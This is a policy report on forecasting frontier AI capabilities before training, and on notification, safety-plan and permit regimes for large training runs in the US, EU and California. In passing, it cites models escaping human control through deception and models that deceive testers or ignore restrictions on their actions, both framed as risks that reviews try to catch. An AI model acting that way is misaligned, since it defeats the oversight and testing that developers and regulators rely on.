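R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R0 is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling R would approach with unlimited training, M is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R0 to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A and B are unrelated to the constants of the same name in the loss formula.

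In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 chip-hours. The curve they fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 chip-hours to predict the result at 45,000. These forecasts extend to two or three times the compute they were based on, compared with ten thousand times for the forecast of GPT-4's loss. They also can't be made until a large part of the run is complete.

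A forecast before the run would have to guess the ceiling, which depends on technical details. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked best in short runs did worse in longer ones. Khatri and colleagues also tested most of their forecasts on problems like those in the training data, so the results don't show how well the curve would predict a new ability, such as hacking.

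*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models can forecast training runs, using records of 682 real runs. Each model was given the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, description and code, and predicted the rest. A forecast scored 0 if it was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 if it was perfect. On smooth loss curves, the best model scored 0.66, slightly ahead of the best purely statistical method at 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best model scored 0.43, while the best statistical method in the main comparison scored 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

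Signs inside the model can sometimes give earlier warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined saved copies of five small language models as they learned to continue a repeated sequence. After about a billion tokens, the models could barely do this, but an internal component that the skill depends on had already reached about ten times its normal strength. The skill had appeared by the next saved copy. The researchers knew which component to look for because others had already worked out how this skill develops. To get the same warning about hacking, a developer would first have to find its precursor. Like forecasts from partial runs, this warning would help a reviewer who checks the model during training more than one who has to decide before training begins.

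### Trends across released models

Forecasters can also ignore the details of a planned run and extend the trend from earlier models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR finds this length by fitting a curve to the model's results on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

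METR estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but recent growth has been faster. For models released from 2023 onwards, METR (2026) cut its estimate of the doubling time from 165 days to 131 after enlarging its set of tasks. This revision raises the expected growth in the horizon over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low and expected more than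 100 hours by December.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that METR's November update put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, progress was near the top of Cotra's January range but well short of the March revision. The comparison is rough because METR had added longer tasks in the meantime. Its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

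The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those times could make each model's horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time. A steady doubling time may therefore not mean steady progress.

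Results on well-defined test tasks may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Claims about AI replacing researchers may therefore be overstated if they rest on benchmark scores. The gap is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can choose the well-defined tasks that models do best.

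### Forecasts of dangerous abilities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same approach to hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving any single model out of the February data changed the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate seemed fairly secure, but this check could not detect a change in the trend itself. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

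A reviewer would have expected task length to grow 2.8-fold in a year using the November figure, or 5.9-fold using the February figure. Both forecasts would have been too low for the models that came next. AISI could not say by how much, because those models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

Biology is harder, because the main question is how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and answering it takes experiments with people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that large studies of this kind can take months, while new models appear much more often. It proposes using results from older models to estimate a formula:

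U = β1 × BM1 + β2 × BM2 + … + βn × BMn

U is the additional harmful ability that people gain from the model, each BM is the model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is the weight that past studies suggest for that benchmark. The formula is a proposal, so it has no track record. Because there are few human studies to fit the weights to, a formula with many weights could easily match past results and still predict badly. A reviewer who used it before training would also have to forecast the benchmark scores, which adds the errors described above.

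### Methods a reviewer could use

A reviewer without access to the developer's experiments could start with public models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few general measures of ability, found how these rise with compute within each family of models, and related them to the score they wanted to predict. The method worked for several abilities that others had called emergent. But each developer turns compute into ability at a different rate, so the reviewer has to assume that the new model will resemble its developer's earlier ones.

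*Prescriptive Scaling* estimates the high end of the capabilities that models with a given amount of pretraining reach after post-training. For a safety review, this is more useful than an average because the reviewer mainly wants to know how capable the model could be.

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict abilities that small models do not yet show. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. They measured how that scale changes with the amount of fine-tuning data, and used this to estimate the scale at which a model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning. In some cases their predictions were correct for models trained with up to four times the compute. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the method can predict about ten months ahead at best.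 Applying it to weapons or hacking would also mean training small models to do dangerous things.

Developers' safety frameworks call for forecasts too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 asked for informal forecasts of whether further training would improve a model's test results before the next full round of testing. An informal forecast has no stated margin of error, and outsiders can score it only if the company publishes it. METR made a more explicit forecast in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated time horizons aggressively over six months and found that further development would pose a low risk if trends held. METR could not rule out that a new algorithm or an especially large increase in compute would break the trend. The forecast is therefore weakest for especially large runs, which an early review would mainly exist to examine.

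| Method | How far ahead it has worked | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss formula fitted to the developer's own small runs | 10,000 times the compute | Very small for GPT-4 |
| Average score over many tasks, from compute | 10 times the compute | About 6 percentage points |
| Score on a single task, from compute | 10 times the compute | About 18 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning small models | Up to 4 times the compute | Correct in some cases |
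| Reinforcement learning curve | 2 to 3 times the compute already spent | Small on mathematics problems like those in training |
| Trend in METR's time horizons | Months to a year | Doubling time revised by a fifth, single horizons uncertain by a factor of 2.3 |
| Trend in AISI's cybersecurity tasks | Months | Doubling time revised by two-fifths in three months, then too slow for the next two models |

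### What developers add after the forecast

Even an accurate forecast of a pretrained model's capabilities would soon be out of date, because developers can improve the model after pretraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would produce the same gain as techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. On a relevant benchmark, most of the techniques matched the gain from more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched the gain from more than a twentyfold increase. At the current growth rate, training compute takes between one and two years to grow that much. The gains apply to particular tasks and won't necessarily multiply when a developer combines several techniques.

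Longer reasoning has a similar effect. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures its trend, because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. In its simulations of attacks on company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks results would probably still improve beyond that. Anyone forecasting a model's hacking ability therefore has to state how much computing power the attacker can use to run it.

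The finished model may also keep changing. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one performed better. It completed both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had completed before. A forecast of Mythos Preview's abilities could therefore have been right about one version and wrong about the other.

New training methods can make forecasting tools less accurate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used AI judges to estimate the abilities of newer models by comparing their written work on old tests with that of earlier models. The judges did well on models released up to half a year later, but underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025. The judges could also read the finished model's work, which a reviewer cannot do before training.

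### Questions a review can answer before launch

A reviewer can examine the developer's security without a forecast of what the model will be able to do. The cluster, the storage for saved copies of the model and the list of staff with access all exist before training starts, and outside experts can try to steal a dummy file of the same size as the weights. The forecast matters only for deciding how strong the security has to be.

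The reviewer can also inspect the shutdown plan by asking who has authority to stop the run, how quickly they could do it and what would happen to the saved copies of the model. It can then have the developer practise a shutdown on a smaller run. It can also check whether the training data includes material that would be hard to remove later.

A reviewer can estimate a plausible range for a planned model's capabilities. Suppose the best current model has a horizon of 40 hours and the planned model will be ready in eight months. Its horizon would be about 94 hours if horizons double every 196 days, and 187 hours if they double every 3.6 months. Errors in the human completion times could make the true figure 2.3 times lower or higher, so a cautious range is 41 to 430 hours. If a law required strict security for any model above 30 hours, the reviewer could demand that security before launch,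 because the whole range is above 30. If the requirement started at 200 hours, the forecast could not show whether the model would meet that threshold, and the reviewer would have to choose between preparing for the upper end of the range and waiting for tests. A break in the trend could also put the model outside the range.

Nobody can yet tell from a training plan whether a model will cross a particular threshold for hacking or biological weapons, unless the threshold is far from the expected result. The methods above also predict only task performance, not whether the model will deceive its testers or ignore restrictions on its actions. Such behavior depends partly on post-training, which the developer may not have designed when the run begins. Before the run starts, the reviewer can still ask the developer to write down which test results would make it stop the run or withhold the model.

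## Duties to notify a government of planned training runs

An outside body can question a developer before a training run only if it knows the run is planned. A notification duty provides that information. The European Union has such a duty now, and the United States had a limited one for less than fifteen months.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect regular reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

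The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and was useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. A rule later proposed by the Commerce Department under the order (Federal Register, 2024) lists three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to the version that customers used.

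Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will have such abilities, so the duty depended in practice on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The Commerce Department could change both figures as the technology developed.

A company above the threshold had to report:

- its current and planned training, including how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers
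- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute. Section 705 lets the President demand information and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to carry out the Act, including to study whether American industry can support national defence. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure.

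Section 705 authorizes the government only to gather information, so the reporting duty did not let the Commerce Department refuse a training run, delay it or attach conditions to it. A company that reported an alarming plan on time had complied with the law and could start training.

The official reasons for collecting the reports were mostly military and did not include preventing a dangerous run. The government wanted to know whether to stimulate development of more such models, whether existing ones were reliable and secure enough for defence products, and which hostile uses to prepare for.

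### The 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also administers export controls, began with a single mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so outsiders have little way to judge how useful the answers were.

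On 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed to replace the survey with regular reports. A company would email the Bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any run above 10^26 operations planned for the following six months. The Bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

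This schedule would have given officials plenty of warning of a run planned well ahead. A company that expected to start on 1 October would have had to say so by 15 April, five and a half months earlier. The schedule would have worked less well for late decisions. If a company decided on 20 April to start the hypothetical 70-day run on 1 May, it would already have filed its April notice, and its next would be due on 15 July, six days after training ended. Few companies plan a run of this size in eleven days, but a company that wanted to avoid early scrutiny could postpone its formal decision until just after a filing date. A minimum period between notice and launch would have closed this gap.

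The proposal also changed the definition of a reportable cluster. The order had covered machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits a second and capable of 10^20 operations a second. The Bureau raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the single-data-centre requirement, so a cluster spread over several well-connected sites would count.

A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach the proposal's threshold of 10^20 operations a second, at the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The proposal didn't specify a precision, and in 8-bit arithmetic about 50,600 would be enough. The hypothetical run uses 50,000 chips, so its developer would have had to report the run but not the cluster. A cluster exactly at the threshold would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

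The proposal was less clear about post-training. It counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, but it applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold and did not say whether to add successive runs together. The developer described earlier, which improved one model in ten smaller rounds, might never have had to report.

The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms. It put the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies. Even at $200 an hour, the whole industry would have spent $1 million a year, less than the cost of one day of the hypothetical run.

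### Objections to the proposal

The most basic objection was that the President had no authority to impose this duty. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes the comments the Bureau received, including one from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency statute and that the government should not use it in ordinary times for purposes with no direct link to defence production. Several prominent Republicans had said much the same about the order itself. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar concern in 1992, when he signed a renewal of the Act but complained that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into people's lives.

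Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought this was a reasonable policy complaint but a weak legal argument. Section 705 is broadly worded and does not require surveys to end. Presidents of both parties had also used the Act for purposes far from arms production, including supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. But the Bureau's earlier studies under section 705 had each produced a single report on an industry, whereas this one would have continued indefinitely. It would also have let the Bureau ask about almost anything, because the list of topics was only a minimum. The argument that section 705 authorizes the reporting looks stronger for the January survey than for a permanent system.

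The companies that would have had to report objected less. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted the Bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and effective AI remained available. The leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and none opposed mandatory reporting in principle.

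OpenAI had a practical reason to want a limit on how officials used the reports. *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024), a memo by the law firm Skadden, warned that the information could lead to export controls or other restrictions on foreign access to the models. A company's own filings might then help the government close off a market to it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, thought the proposal was too weak. In its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the institute pointed out that important developments can happen within days, between quarterly reports, and asked that companies report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them. It also wanted the raw results of red-team tests, because averages can hide a rare but catastrophic answer. Finally, it asked for a confidential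 channel for employees who thought their company's report was misleading.

The Institute's most ambitious request was a national register of large collections of AI chips. Under the Bureau's proposal, officials would have relied mainly on companies to report their own training runs. With a register, they could have checked those reports against chipmakers' sales and data centres' records. This would have helped most with companies that reported nothing, the case a self-reporting duty handles worst. The register would also have required far more companies to file reports.

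### Revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. A second order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required senior White House advisers to review every rule, policy and other action taken under the revoked order. Bullock had expected an amended version of the Bureau's proposal to take effect soon, unless a new administration changed course. The Bureau had not finalised the proposal when Trump revoked the order, so the quarterly reports never began under that order.

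The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports, provided that Congress keeps renewing the Act, as it has done many times. A duty that depends on an executive order can also end in a day, so a legislature that wants companies to plan around the duty has good reason to put it in a statute.

The order was revoked just as models were starting to exceed the Bureau's threshold. In September 2024, the Bureau thought the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Grok 3, the first model above it by Epoch AI's count, came out the month after the revocation, and its developer probably did much of the training while the order was still in force. Since outsiders can't see the survey answers and the regular reports never started, the American experience provides little evidence about whether notification works.

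### The duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets that condition or "it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

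The second half of that deadline can make notice due before training starts. In the invented example, the developer knew from its own plans that the model would cross the threshold, so if it settled those plans eight weeks before launch, its notice was due at least six weeks before launch. If only the crossing counted, the developer could wait until about the twentieth day of the run, two weeks after passing 10^25 FLOP on the sixth day. More than a quarter of the run would be over by then.

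Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. It states that training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so providers can know before training is completed whether they will meet the threshold (text as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Because the recital refers to the completion of training rather than its start, a company that settled its plans a week before launch could still notify a week after it. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission narrows this gap by expecting providers to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins.

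The European notice contains much less than the American reports would have. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must show that the model meets the threshold and may argue that it poses no systemic risk despite its size. Article 52 does not require a forecast of dangerous abilities or a description of how the company will protect the model's weights. A developer could meet the notification duty with little more than a calculation, although other parts of the Act require documentation and risk management.

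The European rule also covers some cases that the American proposal might have missed. Because the threshold applies to total training compute, the developer with ten rounds of post-training would have had to notify before it finished pretraining. The European Commission says the rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They may not cover a model that a foreign company trains only for its own use outside the EU, however capable the model is.

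If a company fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative once it learns of the model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models by fining a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and by restricting a model's sale in the EU. These powers do not let the Commission veto training, but they give companies a reason to take notification seriously. The American order gave companies no similar incentive once they had reported.

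Late notice is harder to prove than a failure to notify, because the Commission has to show when the company knew its model would cross the threshold. The evidence for that is in the company's planning documents and chip contracts. The notices also go to the Commission and not to the public, so outsiders have difficulty judging how many companies comply or how early.

### What to share, and with whom

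Neither law settled how much a useful notice should contain. Belfield's list, mentioned earlier, is the most detailed answer, and Belfield also considers who should see each item.

| Information before the run | What others could do with it | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers reserve staff, and public services prepare | Undecided. Rivals could work out release dates |
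| Expected FLOP | Officials see which legal thresholds apply | Undecided. Rivals could work out costs |
| Description of the data | Officials check for biological sequences and protection against tampering | Undecided. Companies guard their data, and details could help copyright lawsuits |
| Expected capabilities and risk level | Governments prepare, and anyone can compare the forecast with the result | Undecided, for the same commercial reasons |
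| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Officials check that the company is watching for surprises | The public, apart from anything that reveals weaknesses |
| Location, owner, capacity and power source of the cluster | Officials check for secret runs and estimate emissions | The public, or only governments where publication adds risk |
| Security measures | Cyber agencies offer help | The public learns whether security is adequate, governments get the details |
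| Names of testers, with their time and resources | Testers prepare, and the public can check whether the tests took place | The public |

Where the table says "undecided", Belfield sees a substantial public benefit and a possible commercial cost, but does not say which is greater. The voluntary Seoul commitments of 2024 make a similar comparison. They allow a company to withhold information from the public if disclosing it would do commercial damage out of proportion to the benefit to society, but the company should still share the details with its government.

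Some secrets on the list may come out anyway. Belfield notes that satellite images often show a large cluster's gas turbines or its connection to a power plant. But a detailed account of how a company protects its weights would be very useful to a thief. A good compromise is for the company to name the security standard it meets instead, such as one of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

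Belfield also answers the worry that companies could use the notices to coordinate and weaken competition. Publishing information, or giving it to a government, should not break competition law. The risk comes from a few rivals exchanging information privately.

The expected capability level is the least reliable item in a notification, because developers can't yet predict specific dangerous abilities well, but it may be the one most worth recording. If a company records in advance how capable it expects its model to be, officials can compare the forecast with the result, even if they keep the forecast confidential. A large error in either direction would help them judge how far to trust the company's next forecast. Article 52 does not require a forecast, and the American proposal did not list one among its required topics, though the Bureau could have asked for one.

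### How experts rate registration

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce the risks of the largest models, including "pre-registration of large training runs". The experts said whether they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and other serious threats to public health; disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital networks; damage to democratic processes; and bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

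Registration did badly. The table compares it with a risk assessment before training and a third-party audit of the finished model before release.

| | Registration of large runs | Pre-development risk assessment | Third-party audit before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces weapons and health risks | 46% | 66% | 87% |
| Reduces disruption of critical sectors | 42% | 61% | 79% |
| Reduces bias | 34% | 53% | 79% |
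| Reduces damage to democracy | 32% | 55% | 62% |
| Among the expert's ten best measures | 18% | 34% | 64% |
| Not feasible yet | 1.3% | 6.3% | 2.3% |

For weapons and health risks, registration tied for last among the 27 measures. Between 18% and 24% of the experts were neutral about its effect on each risk, so the low scores partly reflect indifference. Poor enforcement does not explain the scores, because Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it.

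Only a quarter of the 303 people invited to the survey took part, and fewer than 8% of participants worked in industry. Specialists in AI safety were the largest group, at 38%, which makes the result more surprising because one might expect them to favour early oversight. Several people behind the survey, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which wanted the American reporting rule to go further.

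A likely explanation is that the survey asked whether each measure would reduce risk, and a notice reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Experts who didn't assume that anyone would act on it would rate it low. The experts preferred an assessment before training to registration alone, although some of them doubted that anyone can forecast a model's risks well enough to do one. Almost none of them thought registration infeasible, so it remains an easy measure with a modest expected benefit.

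### What notice achieves by itself

The clearest benefit of notice is time to prepare. Studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous biology can take months, and testers can design the experiment and recruit participants while the model is still training. With five and a half months' warning and a run of 70 days, they would have almost eight months before the model was finished, whereas the testers of GPT-4o had a week. The company would not have to wait for their results, but it could no longer use the excuse that nobody was ready to test the model. Cyber agencies can also help protect the weights before they exist.

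Notices could also supply the list of training runs, including those behind unreleased models, that researchers need to study pressure to release models. A register that records only the start of each run would be much less useful for this research, so a later report on what became of each model matters as much as the first notice.

Officials also learn how to interpret the information developers report. Bullock expected this to be one of the main benefits of the American rule, since almost any stricter system would need officials who know what to ask a developer and can recognise an evasive answer. A legislature could later give officials the power to approve or reject training runs based on the same filings. Supporters see this as a sensible order, because the rules would follow from what officials had learned. Opponents of approval have good reason to see it as the danger of notification,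 and to want a law that specifies what officials may use the reports for.

Cost is a weak objection to a notification duty as narrow as the American one. Open-ended questions could make compliance more expensive, but even if the yearly cost to the whole industry were 100 times the Bureau's estimate, it would still be less than the cost of one hypothetical training run.

Leaks are a more serious problem. An agency that holds the security plans of every leading developer is an attractive target, and a single break-in could expose all of them. The agency can limit the damage by collecting only dates, compute and a stated security level, and sending inspectors to read the detailed plans at the company. Analysts in other agencies would find the filings less useful, but they rarely need to know how a company guards its servers.

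The hardest case is a notice that contains bad news, such as a developer reporting that its next model will probably help novices make a biological weapon and that its security could not stop a foreign intelligence service. Under the American order, officials could have asked more questions, warned the company and told health agencies to prepare, but they could not have stopped the run. They also could not easily have put public pressure on the developer, because the confidentiality that made companies willing to report would have kept officials from publishing what the developer told them.

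## Making training conditional on a permit or a safety plan

A legislature that wants more than notification can either require the developer to write and follow a safety plan before training, which leaves the decision to launch with the company, or forbid the run until a regulator permits it. Americans have proposed both since 2023. California's legislature passed a safety-plan bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. No American government has yet required developers to get permission before training.

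### The calls for review in 2023

One of the earliest suggestions came from a developer, OpenAI, which wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that at some point it might be important to get "independent review before starting to train future systems". OpenAI didn't say who should do the review or how large a model would need one. In March the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* quoted the passage and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

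The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Developers were to use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. No leading developer paused, although thousands of people signed the letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched xAI a few months later.

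Politicians soon began to discuss licensing, which would be permanent. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To qualify, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, controlling its data and reporting incidents. The framework did not require licensed companies to get permission for each training run, so they could presumably have started a much larger one without another review.

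*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey of experts from companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded to 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. On average, they agreed with every statement, including one that companies should assess the risks before training powerful models. Agreement reached 98% for pre-deployment risk assessments and for third-party model audits. But the statements were about what companies should do, which is much easier to support than a law that lets officials stop them.

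### California's safety plan

California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, came closer than any other bill to tying a legal duty to the start of training. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Before starting to train one, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to fully shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled, and write a detailed safety and security protocol. The developer also had to publish the protocol, with sensitive parts removed, and send a copy to the state's attorney general.

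The protocol had to explain how the company would test for "critical harms", such as help with a weapon that causes mass casualties or cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage. It also had to describe the conditions under which the company would shut the model down. The company would run the tests later, before it released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

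No official had to approve any of this, so a company with a weak protocol could start the run on schedule. The attorney general could seek penalties mainly after serious harm or when there was an imminent threat. The civil penalty for a first violation was at most 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, on top of any damages. For the hypothetical 70-day run, the maximum would be between $13 million and $25 million. An earlier draft would have created a new state agency to receive developers' safety certifications, but legislators removed that provision in August 2024.

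A written plan can still matter in court. If a company promised to stop when a test reached a certain result and then carried on, the attorney general could use that as evidence that it had not taken reasonable care. This gives companies a reason to follow their plans, but also to write vague ones.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic said after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, mainly over which models it covered. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections apply to any rule based on compute, whether it takes effect before or after training.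 A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but does not require an acceptable plan before a run starts.

### Permits for each run

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill called the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act*. The bill would create a federal agency to sort AI systems into tiers of concern. Developers of systems in the high tiers would need one permit before training and another before deployment. Makers of narrow tools, such as fraud detectors, could claim an exemption with a short form. The agency could also halt dangerous work in an emergency.

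*Certified Safe*, a proposal by Salvador from the same year, describes the most detailed permit system, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would enter the system when it planned to train a model above some large compute threshold, and would then need a Training Authorization from the regulator. The authorization would contain the details of the model, a timetable for training, estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress, and confirmation that the agreed safety and security measures were in place.

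The regulator would not have to decide at this point that the finished model would be safe. During training, it would monitor the run and draw up a list of specific requirements for deployment, called the Certification Basis. The developer would design an experiment to test each requirement and carry out the experiments after training. The regulator would verify the results, and a model that met every requirement would receive a card stating the conditions under which the developer could deploy it.

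The developer therefore commits itself to forecasts before training and has to prove its claims afterwards. A regulator could check the capability estimates during the run by testing saved copies of the model. *Certified Safe* recommends such comparisons partly to learn how predictable training is, so even wrong forecasts would have some value.

Salvador wants review to start before training mainly because the model could be stolen, which a permit for sales alone would not prevent. A developer could also use the model internally without telling anyone. *Certified Safe* lists this first among the difficulties of enforcing approval. A regulator already monitoring the training run would have a better chance of noticing such use.

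The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 until the report appeared, despite more than ten million flights a year. But an aircraft company doesn't need the FAA's permission to design a plane or build a prototype, because a prototype in a hangar doesn't endanger the public. The weights of a dangerous model can endanger the public if the company can't protect them, but that is a stronger reason to check security before training than to judge the whole project early.

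The aviation regulator also knows much about why planes crash, and can turn that knowledge into requirements. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would show a model is ready for deployment, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. It says agencies and researchers should urgently start this work and develop better ways to track the use of computing power. If Congress created the permit system before they had finished, its regulator would have the power to refuse models but no settled standard for doing so.

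Justice Douglas's warning about the Michigan reactor also applies here, because the same regulator would authorise the run, watch it for months and then decide whether the company could deploy the model. Congress could reduce the pressure to approve deployment by giving that decision to different officials.

### A gradual path to permission

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a notification requirement could develop into a permission requirement. At first, companies would only have to tell the government about planned frontier runs. As models became more dangerous, a company would also have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, similar to the "safety case" for a nuclear power plant. The argument would include evidence about the model's expected capabilities and risks, the company's security, and its plans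 for testing. Independent assessors would comment on it, or auditors would carry out the assessment themselves.

In the last stage, the regulator would have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If the company could not convince the regulator that the risks were low enough, the run would not take place. Belfield doesn't say how low the risks would have to be. A rocket regulator can estimate the chance that debris will hit someone on the ground and compare it with a fixed limit, but there is no agreed way to calculate a similar figure for a model.

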